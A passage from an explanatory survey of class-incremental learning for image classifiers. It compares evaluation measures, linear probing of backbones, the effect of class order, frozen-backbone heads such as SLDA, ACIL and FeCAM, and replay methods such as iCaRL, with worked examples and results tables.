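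The table compares these measures for five imaginary networks after the last of several equal steps, with 50 base and 50 new classes.

| Base / new accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy | Harmonic mean | Base-to-new ratio | Area under $G(\alpha)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 40 | 60 | 53.3 | 2.00 | 52.3 |
| 65 / 55 | 60 | 59.6 | 1.18 | 58.1 |
| 40 / 80 | 60 | 53.3 | 0.50 | 67.7 |
| 30 / 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
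| 80 / 0 | 40 | 0.0 | undefined | 24.5 |

The harmonic mean is the same for accuracies of 80/40 and 40/80 percent, so it doesn't show which group has the higher accuracy. A high value doesn't guarantee balance either. Accuracies of 95 and 50 percent give 65.5, which is higher than the 59.6 of the much more balanced network in the table.

Tang and colleagues also object that the harmonic mean's scale is uneven. If base accuracy is 80 percent, one more point of new-class accuracy adds about 1.6 points to the harmonic mean when new-class accuracy is 10 percent, but only about 0.65 when it is 60 percent. The same difference in new-class accuracy therefore looks larger between weak methods than between strong ones. The harmonic mean also weights the two groups equally regardless of size, so the first 5 new classes in a few-shot sequence count as much as all 60 base classes.

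The ratio shows the direction of the imbalance but not the level of accuracy, so a network that is equally inaccurate on all classes gets a perfect score of 1.0.

The area under $G(\alpha)$ can be nearly the same for opposite failures. In Tang and colleagues' calculations, the lazy network scored 49.92, and an imaginary network that forgot every base class but classified every new class perfectly scored 49.86. The full curves would distinguish them, because at $\alpha = 0$ one is at 0 percent and the other at 100.

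The area is also not fully neutral between base and new classes. If $s$ is the number of base classes divided by the number of all new classes so far, integrating the formula gives the base classes a weight of $1 - \ln(1+s)/s$. In the few-shot benchmark, this weight is 79 percent after the first new step. After the last step it is 39 percent, so the area favours the new classes even though the base classes are still 60 percent of all classes.

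Average accuracy, the usual score, can hide a large improvement on new classes. Tang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the base classes of miniImageNet and compared it with a version that also used features from its intermediate layers. Adding these features barely changed the average accuracy, from 68.74 to 68.80 percent, but raised the mean accuracy on new classes from 22.81 to 42.99 percent.

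When Peng and colleagues switched to a loss that packs each class's features more tightly, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 46.2 to 49.5 percent, but the harmonic mean of base and new accuracy fell from 31.4 to 25.2. This fits the neural-collapse account, in which tighter base classes leave less room for new ones. When Peng and colleagues then trained with extra layers between the backbone and the head and discarded those layers afterwards, final accuracy stayed at 49.5 percent but the harmonic mean rose to 43.8. The two scores imply that the extra layers lowered base accuracy from roughly 72 to 59 percent and raised new accuracy from roughly 15 to 35 percent.

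Even when accuracy is reported separately for base and new classes, a gap between the two doesn't prove that the predictions are biased. The new classes may be harder, or the network may have had only five images of each. If joint training on the same classes also does worse on the new ones, part of the gap comes from their difficulty.

It also matters which classes the network predicts when it is wrong. Suppose the network with accuracies of 80 and 40 percent is tested on an equal number of images per class, and confuses base classes only with each other. If it mislabels new-class images only as base classes, it gives 80 percent of all images a base-class label. If it mislabels them only as other new classes, it gives half of all images a base-class label. The accuracies, harmonic mean and ratio are the same in both cases, but the network's predictions favour base classes only in the first.

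A confusion matrix counts how often the network gives each label to images of each class, so it shows whether the network mislabels new-class images as base classes. The matrix that Peng and colleagues published shows that some preference for base classes remains when each new class has only one training image. In *Consistency-Driven Calibration and Matching for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the harmonic mean as a main score but also examined which wrong labels the network gave. On miniImageNet, the network often labelled new-class images as old classes even after the researchers had corrected the new prototypes.

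### Whether the features improve after the base step

To evaluate the features separately from the head, researchers can retrain only the head on the full data of all classes, as Wu and colleagues did. This test is called linear probing when the head is linear.

Magistri and colleagues use linear probing to estimate how much a learner could gain by continuing to train its backbone. They define "plasticity potential" as the gap between joint training and a backbone frozen after the first $C_0$ classes:

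$$\Delta(C_0) = A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{probe}}(C_0)$$

ResNet-18 backbones were trained on the first 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100, and each was then probed on all 100 classes. The gap was much larger after 10 classes than after 50. When a benchmark's first step contains many classes, methods therefore have less to gain from learning new features, and a frozen backbone looks better.

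Kim and Han (2023) give an idea of the size of this effect in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their network trained jointly on all the classes reached 70.8 percent accuracy. A backbone trained on 500 classes scored 60.4 percent when they probed it on all 1,000, a plasticity potential of 10.4 points. A backbone trained on only 100 classes scored about 35 percent, a potential of about 36 points.

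Plasticity potential depends on the benchmark and the network, so it can't show whether a particular method uses that potential. Kim and Han tested this by probing each method's backbone after every step. They used a ResNet-18 for each method, with 500 base classes, five steps of 100 new classes each, and 20 exemplars per old class. The table gives probe accuracy on all 1,000 classes, then final accuracy with the method's own head.

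| Method | How it treats old knowledge | Probe after base step (%) | Probe after last step (%) | Change (points) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with exemplars | Replay only | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 | 31.5 |
| iCaRL | Replay and distillation of outputs | 61.8 | 53.9 | −7.9 | 17.2 |
| LUCIR | Keeps features pointing in similar directions | 62.1 | 62.8 | +0.7 | 41.0 |
| SS-IL | Separates the softmax for old and new classes | 62.5 | 63.5 | +1.0 | 59.8 |
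| PODNet | Keeps intermediate outputs similar | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 | 58.6 |
| AANet with LUCIR | Combines a fixed and a trainable branch | 62.5 | 62.8 | +0.3 | 43.3 |
| AFC | Protects the feature channels that matter most | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| DER | Freezes old backbones and adds a new one | 60.0 | 66.9 | +6.9 | 63.8 |
| Joint training | Has all data so far | 60.4 | 70.8 | +10.4 | 70.8 |

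For five of the methods, training on another 500 classes changed the probe accuracy by at most one point, so their final features were about as useful for all 1,000 classes as those learned from the first 500. Even with a perfect head, these methods would have stayed 7 to 8 points below joint training.

Overall probe accuracy can stay the same if gains on new classes cancel losses on old ones, so Kim and Han also measured it separately for each step's classes. With AFC, it hardly changed for any group of classes, so the backbone had neither forgotten nor learned much. With LUCIR and AANet, accuracy on a group rose a little when the network trained on it and fell back afterwards. With joint training, accuracy on each new group rose sharply when its data arrived, and accuracy on the base classes also improved, so learning new classes can help with old ones.

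Kim and Han then compared the backbones before and after the incremental steps with centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure takes the features that two networks produce for the same images and checks whether the networks agree about which images are similar. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of features, centred and with one row per image, then $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ hold the similarities between all pairs of images, and

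$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

where $\langle K, L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of similarities match up to scale. For fine-tuning with exemplars, CKA was fairly high in the early layers and much lower in the later ones. For AFC, it stayed high in all layers.

The CKA values come from images of base classes, so a high value is evidence that the network preserved its old features, but not that it failed to learn useful features for new classes. The probe results and the plots of images from the last 100 classes are better evidence of that failure. For AFC, AANet, PODNet and LUCIR, the features of these images were nearly the same before and after the network trained on their classes.

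A backbone trained on 500 classes can still learn more, since joint training gained 10.4 points from the same starting point and DER gained 6.9. Kim and Han also tested AFC and DER with ten equal steps of 100 classes, which leaves much more to gain. AFC's probe accuracy rose only from 42.1 to 48.8 percent, while DER ended at 64.8 percent and joint training at 70.8. The same pattern appeared when they gave the images in each new step a different distortion, such as noise or blur, with AFC gaining 1.3 points and DER gaining 12.0.

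DER's network grows to six backbones after five new steps, so some of its advantage may come from its size. The methods in the comparison are from 2022 or earlier, so the results don't show whether more recent ones have the same weakness.

The table also shows that final accuracy is a poor measure of feature quality. LUCIR and AFC end with almost the same probe accuracy, but AFC's final accuracy is 18 points higher, a difference that must come mostly from the head. Kim and Han also froze the backbone after the base step and trained only new rows of the head, without exemplars. This reached 60.5 percent final accuracy and 67.2 percent average incremental accuracy, better on both measures than every method in the table except DER. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that the backbone learned anything after the base step.

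### How much the class order changes the result

Results also depend on which classes arrive first and which arrive together. Researchers usually test three to five random orders and report the mean and standard deviation. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined what this misses by trying every order on a small problem. They divided six classes into three steps of two, which can be done in $6!/(2!)^3 = 90$ ways. With 100 classes in ten steps of ten, there are about $10^{92}$ ways.

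They compared the full range of final accuracies with the range from three random orders. They also tested their own protocol, EDGE, which uses one order chosen to be easy, one chosen to be hard and one random order. These are some of their results on CIFAR-100, in percent:

| Method | All 90 orders | Three random orders | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P (pretrained) | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
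| RanPAC (pretrained) | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| iCaRL | 36.3–53.3 | 43.0–43.0 | 38.5–43.3 |
| DER | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |

For L2P, which learns small additional inputs for a pretrained network, results varied by 3.5 points across the random class orders, out of a full range of more than 20. The random orders also made the worst case of elastic weight consolidation look better than DER's, when it was worse. The order hardly mattered for RanPAC, which builds its classifier on pretrained features.

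EDGE uses class names to choose the orders in which classes are learned. A pretrained text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the protocol uses these vectors to measure how similar the classes in consecutive steps are. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, into the same step, so consecutive steps have little in common. The easy order spreads similar classes over different steps. The idea is that a network has to change more, and so forgets more, when the next step is very different from the last.

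Lai and colleagues found that most methods did better when consecutive steps were similar, at least in the six-class problem. Confusion between steps should have the opposite effect, because a network that never trains on apples and pears together ought to find them harder to tell apart. But similarity clearly doesn't explain everything. EDGE found the lowest result for elastic weight consolidation but missed the highest by almost 11 points, and its lowest result for DER was further from the true minimum than the lowest from the random orders.

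Lai and colleagues overstate the case against using random orders to estimate mean accuracy. They calculate that with 100 classes, estimating it to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence takes about 20,000 random orders. Their bound grows with the number of possible orders, but Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a sample mean, doesn't, and it requires only about 185. In practice, far fewer are often enough. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across orders, the mean of three orders is typically off by about 3 points.

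Their argument is much stronger for the extremes. Three random orders have only a 14 percent chance of including one of the worst 5 percent of orders. The usual calculation of the spread, as they describe it, also divides by three instead of two, which understates the variance by a third on average. EDGE's lowest and highest results are therefore its most useful output. Its mean is harder to interpret, because two of the three orders are chosen to be unusual.

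On full-size benchmarks, EDGE found both lower and higher accuracies than random orders did in nearly every case, but nobody can check how close these came to the true extremes. The range of accuracies may well be narrower on these benchmarks than with six classes, where one unlucky pairing affects a third of the data.

Class order matters particularly when measuring base-class bias, because if the base classes in a single order happen to be easier, higher accuracy on them can be mistaken for bias. With 50 base and 50 new classes, researchers can control for this by running the sequence again with the two halves swapped. Each class is then a base class in one run and a new class in the other, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

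### The numbers a study should report

A study doesn't need every measure above, since readers can calculate several of them from the same few accuracies. Eleven numbers per class order are enough to judge most claims:

| Claim | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| The method learns new classes and keeps old ones | Accuracy on the base classes before the first new step, and accuracy on the base classes, the earlier new classes and the newest classes after the last step |
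| The network favours base classes in its predictions | Joint training's accuracy on the base and new classes, and the share of new-class images that the method labels as base classes |
| The backbone keeps learning useful features | Probe accuracy on the base and new classes, both after the base step and after the last step |

Readers can calculate final accuracy, the harmonic mean and the base-to-new ratio from the first row and the number of classes in each group. A study that makes no claim about features can leave out the last row. A study that reports average incremental accuracy should also publish each group's accuracy after every step, so that readers can see how much of the average comes from the base classes.

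The first row should cover several class orders, including at least one chosen to be hard, and show the lowest result as well as the mean. Repeating one order with different random seeds doesn't replace this, because the same classes would have the advantage of coming first every time.

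## The case for freezing the features after the base classes

If the backbone never changes after the base step, the features do not drift, so a class's stored prototype stays as accurate as it was when the class arrived. Only the head still needs training. For several types of head, training step by step gives exactly the same weights as training on all the data at once, and it requires keeping a few running sums but no old images.

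Freezing also saves time and memory. *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Hayes and Kanan, 2019) reports that a method with a backbone trained on the first 100 ImageNet classes and then frozen took 30 minutes for a sequence of 1,000 classes. iCaRL, which keeps training its backbone, took 62 hours on the same hardware. It also stored 3 GB of exemplars, while the frozen method's covariance matrix used 0.001 GB.

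### Heads built from running sums

The simplest head, nearest class mean, gives an image the label of the closest prototype:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_k \lVert f(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{t_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training images of class $k$ and $t_k$ is the sum of their feature vectors. A new class adds one mean and does not change the others. The term $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so multiplying out the square shows that the classifier is a linear head with weights $\mu_k$ and offset $-\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2/2$.

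Nearest class mean treats all directions in feature space alike. In practice, images of one class vary much more in some directions than in others, so the same distance can be normal in one direction and unusual in another. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this with a covariance matrix $S$, which describes how images scatter around their own class mean and is the same for all classes. The score of class $k$ is

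$$z_k = f^\top S_\lambda^{-1}\mu_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^\top S_\lambda^{-1}\mu_k + \log \pi_k, \qquad S_\lambda = S + \lambda I$$

where $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training images and a small $\lambda$ makes sure that the matrix has an inverse.

Hayes and Kanan were the first to use a streaming version of this head, SLDA, on features from a deep network for large-scale image classification. Jučas and Pan compute it from the counts $n_k$, the sums $t_k$ and one second-moment matrix for all classes together, $M = \sum_i f_i f_i^\top$. Each new image of class $k$ adds 1 to $n_k$, $f$ to $t_k$ and $ff^\top$ to $M$. With $n$ images in total, the covariance follows from these totals:

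$$S = \frac{1}{n}\Big(M - \sum_k n_k\, \mu_k \mu_k^\top\Big)$$

Suppose class A has two images with features (2, 0) and (4, 2), and class B has two with features (1, 1) and (1, 3). The table shows the running totals when A arrives first and when B arrives first.

| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ after the first class | $\begin{pmatrix}20&8\\8&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\4&10\end{pmatrix}$ |
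| $M$ after both classes | $\begin{pmatrix}22&12\\12&14\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}22&12\\12&14\end{pmatrix}$ |
| $t_A$ and $t_B$ at the end | (6, 2) and (2, 4) | (6, 2) and (2, 4) |

The totals are the same at the end because addition doesn't depend on order, so the head is the same too. The class means are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the covariance and its inverse are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

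If we set $\lambda = 0$ and omit the class shares, which are equal, class A gets weights (10, −4) and offset −13, and class B gets weights (0, 2) and offset −2. A test image with features (4, 5) scores 7 for A and 8 for B, so SLDA labels it B. Nearest class mean would label it A, because its squared distance is 17 to A's mean and 18 to B's.

Hayes and Kanan's original version depends slightly on the order of the images. It updates the covariance directly and weights each image's deviation by $t/(t+1)$, where $t$ is the number of images so far, across all classes. An exact update would use only the number of earlier images of the same class. The effect is probably small on ImageNet, because leaving the covariance fixed after the base step lowered their overall score only from 0.752 to 0.748.

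Ridge regression fits the head so that each image scores close to 1 for its own class and close to 0 for the others, with a penalty $\gamma$ on large weights. If $X$ holds one feature vector per row and $Y$ holds the target scores, the solution is

$$W = (X^\top X + \gamma I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ is the same $M$ as before, and column $k$ of $X^\top Y$ is the class sum $t_k$. So this head needs only totals that SLDA already keeps.

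Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *ACIL*, store the inverse $R = (M + \gamma I)^{-1}$ and update it when new images $X_{\text{new}}$ arrive. If $R'$ is the updated inverse, the old classes' weights become

$$W'_{\text{old}} = R' R^{-1} W_{\text{old}} = W_{\text{old}} - R' X_{\text{new}}^\top X_{\text{new}} W_{\text{old}}$$

and the new classes' weights are $R' X_{\text{new}}^\top Y_{\text{new}}$. The first equality holds because $R^{-1}W_{\text{old}}$ recovers the old class sums, which the new images don't change. As in plain fine-tuning, the update lowers the old classes' scores on new images. But $R'$ also contains the second moments of all the old images, so the result is the best fit to old and new data together.

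In experiments on CIFAR-100 with 50 base classes, Zhuang and colleagues measured an average incremental accuracy of 66.30 percent with 5 new steps and 66.01 percent with 50. They attribute small differences like this to rounding errors. Even with perfect arithmetic, only the final accuracy has to be identical. The averages would still differ somewhat, because accuracy is measured at different numbers of classes when there are more steps.

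Before applying ridge regression, ACIL multiplies the backbone's features by a fixed random matrix and sets negative values to zero, which turns 64 features into 8,000 on CIFAR-100. Without this expansion, average incremental accuracy fell to 52.99 percent, because a linear fit to 64 features is too simple. *DS-AL* (2024) has two streams, and its main stream also consists of a frozen backbone, a random projection and a linear layer with a closed-form solution.

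The expansion takes a lot of memory. An 8,000 by 8,000 matrix has 64 million entries, about ten times as many numbers as it takes to store 20 images for each CIFAR-100 class. But storing 20 full-size ImageNet images for each of 1,000 classes takes more memory than the matrix, about 3 billion numbers.

Separate organisations can also combine their sums without sharing images. *Partition-Invariant Federated Class-Incremental Learning via Closed-Form Aggregation of Sufficient Statistics* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a related regression head, combining compact summaries from many clients gives the same classifier as training centrally on the same data, however the data are divided. This would suit hospitals that can't pool their patients' images.

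Their head collects statistics for each class's output separately and starts only when the class arrives, so the output for a new class is never trained on old images as negative examples. *CIFNet* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. Both methods store some old feature vectors to make up for it, which takes memory. ACIL doesn't need them, because its second-moment matrix covers all classes and the old images already count as examples with a target score of 0 for the new class.

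### Heads that account for the shape of each class

SLDA assumes that all classes scatter in the same way. Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *FeCAM* that this assumption is poor for a frozen backbone. They trained a network on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then classified all 100. Nearest class mean worked well for the base classes but much less well for the new ones. The backbone had packed the base classes into round clusters, while the new classes were more spread out and irregular.

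FeCAM therefore stores a covariance matrix $S_k$ for each class and measures distance relative to that class's own spread:

$$D_k = (f - \mu_k)^\top S_k^{-1} (f - \mu_k)$$

This distance did far better on the new classes. Each $S_k$ depends only on images of its own class, which are all available when the class arrives, so it never needs updating.

A class often has fewer images than the backbone has features, which leaves $S_k$ without an inverse, so FeCAM adds constants to the matrix to make it invertible. The new classes also have much larger variances, so even a distant image can look close to them when distance is measured relative to their spread. FeCAM rescales every matrix to have ones on its diagonal, which makes the distances more comparable. Goswami and colleagues call their rule the optimal Bayes classifier, but they leave out a term in the full Gaussian formula, $\log |S_k|$,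 that penalises widely spread classes. The rescaling therefore has to partly compensate for its absence.

With 512 features and 100 classes, FeCAM stores about 26 million covariance entries, compared with about 262,000 for SLDA.

FeTrIL keeps only the class means and makes up features for the old classes. It takes the features of an image from a new class $b$ and shifts them to the position of an old class $a$:

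$$\tilde{f} = f + \mu_a - \mu_b$$

It then trains a linear head on these pseudo-features and the real features of the new classes. The pseudo-features have the right mean, but they keep the scatter of the new class, so their distribution has the wrong shape. Goswami and colleagues' results suggest this matters, since the features of new classes tend to scatter more widely than those of base classes.

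*FeTrIL++* (2024) compares FeTrIL with an upper bound on Tiny ImageNet when the first step contains half the classes. FeTrIL's accuracy was 1.9 points below the bound with 5 new steps, 2.7 with 10 and 3.5 with 20. None of the nine variants tested improved its accuracy by more than half a point on average. So freezing the backbone doesn't make every head exact, and an approximate head can lose more accuracy as the number of steps grows.

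### What exact equality leaves out

The equality with joint training applies only to the head. Training the whole network jointly would also learn features for the later classes, and no head can recover information that the backbone has discarded. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their backbone as "somewhat obsolete" for new classes.

Matching joint training also doesn't guarantee a good head. Ridge regression without ACIL's random expansion matches its jointly trained version exactly too, but was 13 points worse than ACIL. A match doesn't rule out forgetting either. With ACIL, accuracy on the base classes of CIFAR-100 fell by about 9 points over the sequence, because the head had more classes to choose from.

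Hayes and Kanan's ImageNet results show roughly how much freezing the backbone and simplifying the head each reduce accuracy. They divided each method's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest scores) by that of a network trained offline on all classes so far, and averaged this ratio over the sequence. With the backbone frozen after 100 classes, a head trained offline on all the data scored 0.853. Freezing alone therefore reduced accuracy by about 15 percent of the offline network's, even with the old images available. SLDA scored 0.752, so its simpler head reduced accuracy by about another 10 percent of the offline network's.

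Defenders of freezing reply that a broad enough first step gives the backbone general features. Hayes and Kanan repeated their experiment with different numbers of base classes. SLDA outperformed iCaRL with features from only 50 classes, and with 75 it also outperformed Castro and colleagues' end-to-end method. Both methods started from 100 classes and kept training their backbones on the other 900. Hayes and Kanan therefore urge researchers to test a trained head on a frozen backbone first, to check whether training the backbone further helps.

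These methods are from 2019 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how freezing compares with newer ones. The 50 classes here also contain about 65,000 photographs, more than the whole CIFAR-100 training set. The argument for freezing is much weaker when the first step has 10 CIFAR-100 classes, with only 5,000 small images.

### How many classes the backbone needs

*TRACE* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of classes directly, using sensor recordings instead of images. Its learner receives two new classes per step. It trains a small convolutional network on the first two classes, freezes the network, and fits a separate autoencoder to the features of each class. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. A new recording gets the label of the class whose autoencoder reconstructs its features best.

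To see what the backbone contributes, they trained it on different numbers of classes before freezing it, from none (random weights) to all of them. They kept everything after the freezing the same. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Classes the backbone trained on | HAR (6 classes) | UWave (8) | DailySports (18) | GrabMyo (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.55 | 92.79 | 98.69 | 73.82 |
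| First 2 | 90.06 | 93.22 | 98.52 | 82.46 |
| First 4 | 92.16 | 94.66 | 98.81 | 86.67 |
| First 8 | – | – | 99.15 | 91.34 |
| All | 94.56 | 96.76 | 99.57 | 95.19 |

On GrabMyo, a dataset of muscle signals, a backbone trained on half the classes closed about 70 percent of the accuracy gap between training on two classes and training on all 16. Part of this gain could come from testing the backbone on classes it had trained on, so Mao and colleagues also measured accuracy on a fixed set of classes that none of these backbones had trained on. Increasing the number of training classes from two to eight raised accuracy on that set by 8.1 points. Broader training therefore made the features more useful for other classes, as the defenders claim.

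The benefit of training the backbone depends heavily on the data. On DailySports, a backbone with random weights already reached almost 99 percent accuracy, so training could add little. The choice of head can matter even more than the backbone's training. On the same frozen GrabMyo features, a class-mean head reached 32.7 percent accuracy and an autoencoder head reached 82.1 percent.

Mao and colleagues use the backbones trained on four or more classes only for diagnosis. A real learner couldn't use them, because training them requires labels from later steps, but it could wait until more classes are available before freezing its backbone. Kim and Han's ImageNet probes suggest that training on more classes before freezing also helps with images, since a backbone trained on 500 classes did far better than one trained on 100.

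### Training the base features with later classes in mind

When a larger first step isn't possible, the learner can still train differently on the base classes it has. In *Mimicking the Oracle* (2022), Shi, Zhou and colleagues first tested whether this could help. During the base step, they rewarded a network for producing features similar to those of a network trained on all 100 classes of an ImageNet subset. Accuracy on the base classes hardly changed, but accuracy in the later steps rose clearly, even with only 10 base classes.

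A real learner has no such network to imitate, so they looked for a property it could copy. In a network trained on 10 classes, nearly all the variation within a class lay along about ten directions in feature space. In networks trained on more classes, it was spread over more directions. They added a penalty to the base step's loss to encourage this wider spread:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\eta}{C d^2} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \lVert K_c \rVert_F^2$$

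$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $C$ is the number of base classes, $d$ is the number of features, and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. $K_c$ is the correlation matrix of the features across images of class $c$, and $\lVert K_c \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The diagonal entries are always 1, so the penalty falls only when different features become less correlated.

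Shi and colleagues combined this with LUCIR, a replay method that keeps feature directions stable. Average incremental accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.0 points when each later step added 10 classes, and by 1.5 to 2.5 points when each added 5, depending on the number of base classes. The gain was largest with 40 base classes. They don't explain why the wider spread helps, but the result fits the neural-collapse account.

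Kim and Han found that LUCIR's features became only slightly more useful after the base step. This finding is relevant to freezing but isn't a direct test of it, because LUCIR keeps training its backbone.

More recent work on base training comes mainly from the few-shot variant, where freezing is common because it limits overfitting. Zhou and colleagues want the backbone to learn more than the few image regions that best separate the base classes. They prove that cross-entropy training moves all the weight onto those regions if shifting weight to them never helps a competing class relative to the correct one. This is a strong assumption because the best region can depend on the competing class. For example, antennae distinguish an ant from a spider but not from a beetle.

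The method learns two sets of reusable patterns from the base images. It trains one set to identify the correct class and the other to capture what that class shares with other base classes. The second set's loss excludes the correct class so that the set can't simply learn the label. The method then retrains the backbone with both sets.

On few-shot CIFAR-100, the method started at 81.25 percent accuracy on the base classes and finished at 58.28 percent on all classes. NC-FSCIL, an earlier method, started higher, at 82.52 percent, but finished lower, at 56.11 percent. Giving up a little base accuracy therefore seems to raise the final overall accuracy, although that figure doesn't show whether the gain came from the new classes.

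NC-FSCIL instead reserves space for future classes by fixing equally spaced positions in feature space for all classes in advance. Wang and colleagues object that fixed positions rely on assumptions about future classes and may not suit them when they arrive. Their method recalculates the positions at each step, choosing the equally spaced arrangement closest to where the classes already are. It trains a small network, the projector, to move the frozen features there. It also corrects new prototypes using attributes that the new classes share with base classes. The method improved the harmonic mean of base-class and new-class accuracy by up to 3.41 points over earlier methods.

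With this flexibility, the method is no longer exactly equal to joint training, because the projector has to train on artificial features drawn around the stored prototypes. The projector also can't recover distinctions that the frozen backbone misses, since it maps images with identical features to the same position.

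## The case for training the whole network with stored examples

A frozen backbone can't learn distinctions that the base classes didn't require. Researchers who continue training the backbone argue that new classes need new features, and that a small set of stored examples lets the backbone and head learn together without forgetting the old classes. Kim and Han's probes support the claim that new classes need new features. But the backbones of most replay methods they tested hardly improved, so storing examples and updating every weight doesn't guarantee better features.

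### Replay for the features, prototypes for the answer

Rebuffi and colleagues designed iCaRL to cope with feature drift. Unlike head weights, a prototype made from exemplars doesn't go out of date, because the learner can pass the stored images through the updated backbone and average their features again.

iCaRL chooses its exemplars by a procedure called herding. It adds one image at a time, always the one that brings the average feature vector of the chosen images closest to the average of the whole class. This produces an ordered list, so when the memory per class shrinks, the learner drops images from the end and the rest still approximate the class mean. The approximation is good. With ten steps of 10 CIFAR-100 classes, using the true class means instead raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

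To train the backbone, iCaRL mixes the new images with the exemplars and gives each class its own output $g_k$ between 0 and 1. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let $q_k$ be the output of the network as it was before the step. The loss for one image is

$$\ell = -\sum_{k\ \text{new}} \big[y_k \log g_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-g_k)\big] - \sum_{k\ \text{old}} \big[q_k \log g_k + (1-q_k)\log(1-g_k)\big]$$

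The sum over old classes is the distillation loss.

Rebuffi and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent. Variants that use exemplars have a budget of 2,000.

| Classes per step | iCaRL | Prototypes, no distillation | Own head, with distillation | Own head, no distillation | Own head, distillation but no exemplars |
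|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

Exemplars made a large difference except with steps of 50 classes. With steps of 10, a network with distillation and its own head scored 59.3 percent with exemplars and 44.4 percent without. Distillation helped less, and with steps of 2 it lowered the head's score by 20 points. A likely reason is that iCaRL's loss gives an exemplar the old network's outputs as targets for the old classes instead of its true label, so the head's mistakes carry over from one step to the next. Classifying with prototypes avoids most of this damage because it uses only the features.

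### One loss for backbone and head

Castro and colleagues wanted the network's own head to make the final prediction. Their loss at step $t$ combines cross-entropy over all classes so far with one distillation term for each earlier step $s$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} L_D^{(s)}, \qquad L_D^{(s)} = -\sum_{k \in \text{step } s} \tilde p_k \log \tilde q_k$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the probabilities that the old and new networks give to class $k$ among the classes of step $s$. The tilde means that each probability is raised to the power $1/T$ and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With $T = 2$, as in the paper, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The less likely classes then count for more, so the new network also has to preserve what the old one learned about which classes resemble each other.

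Each step has four stages:

1. The learner combines the new images with the exemplars and records the old network's scores for every image.
2. It trains all the weights with the full loss, for 40 passes through the data.
3. It cuts the new classes down to as many images as each old class has, and fine-tunes for 30 more passes, starting from a tenth of the earlier learning rate. A temporary distillation term for the new classes protects what the network has just learned about them.
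4. It drops some of the old exemplars and picks new ones by herding.

The next table compares the results on CIFAR-100 with iCaRL's, again with 2,000 exemplars. These averages leave out the first step.

| Classes per step | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro and colleagues | 63.8 | 63.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| iCaRL | 54.1 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 61.8 |
| iCaRL's network with its own head | 34.9 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 |

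On ImageNet, the average top-5 accuracy was 90.4 percent against iCaRL's 85.0 with 100 classes, and 69.4 against 62.5 with 1,000.

The full procedure clearly fixed the head, which in iCaRL was close to useless for small steps. It is much less clear that joint training explains the lead over iCaRL. In a separate test with steps of 10, the joint loss alone reached 53.7 percent, compared with iCaRL's 60.9. Adding altered copies of the training images raised this to 57.9, and adding balanced fine-tuning instead raised it to 58.1. Only the two together beat iCaRL, reaching 64.0. As Wu and colleagues point out, iCaRL ran without the brightness and contrast changes that Castro and colleagues applied to their images, so some of the lead may come from changes that iCaRL could have used too.

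### Repairing the remaining imbalance

When the last 10 classes of CIFAR-100 are added, each has 500 images, while the memory holds about 22 images of each old class. By the earlier calculation, this imbalance alone gives each new class a score advantage of about 3.1 over each old class.

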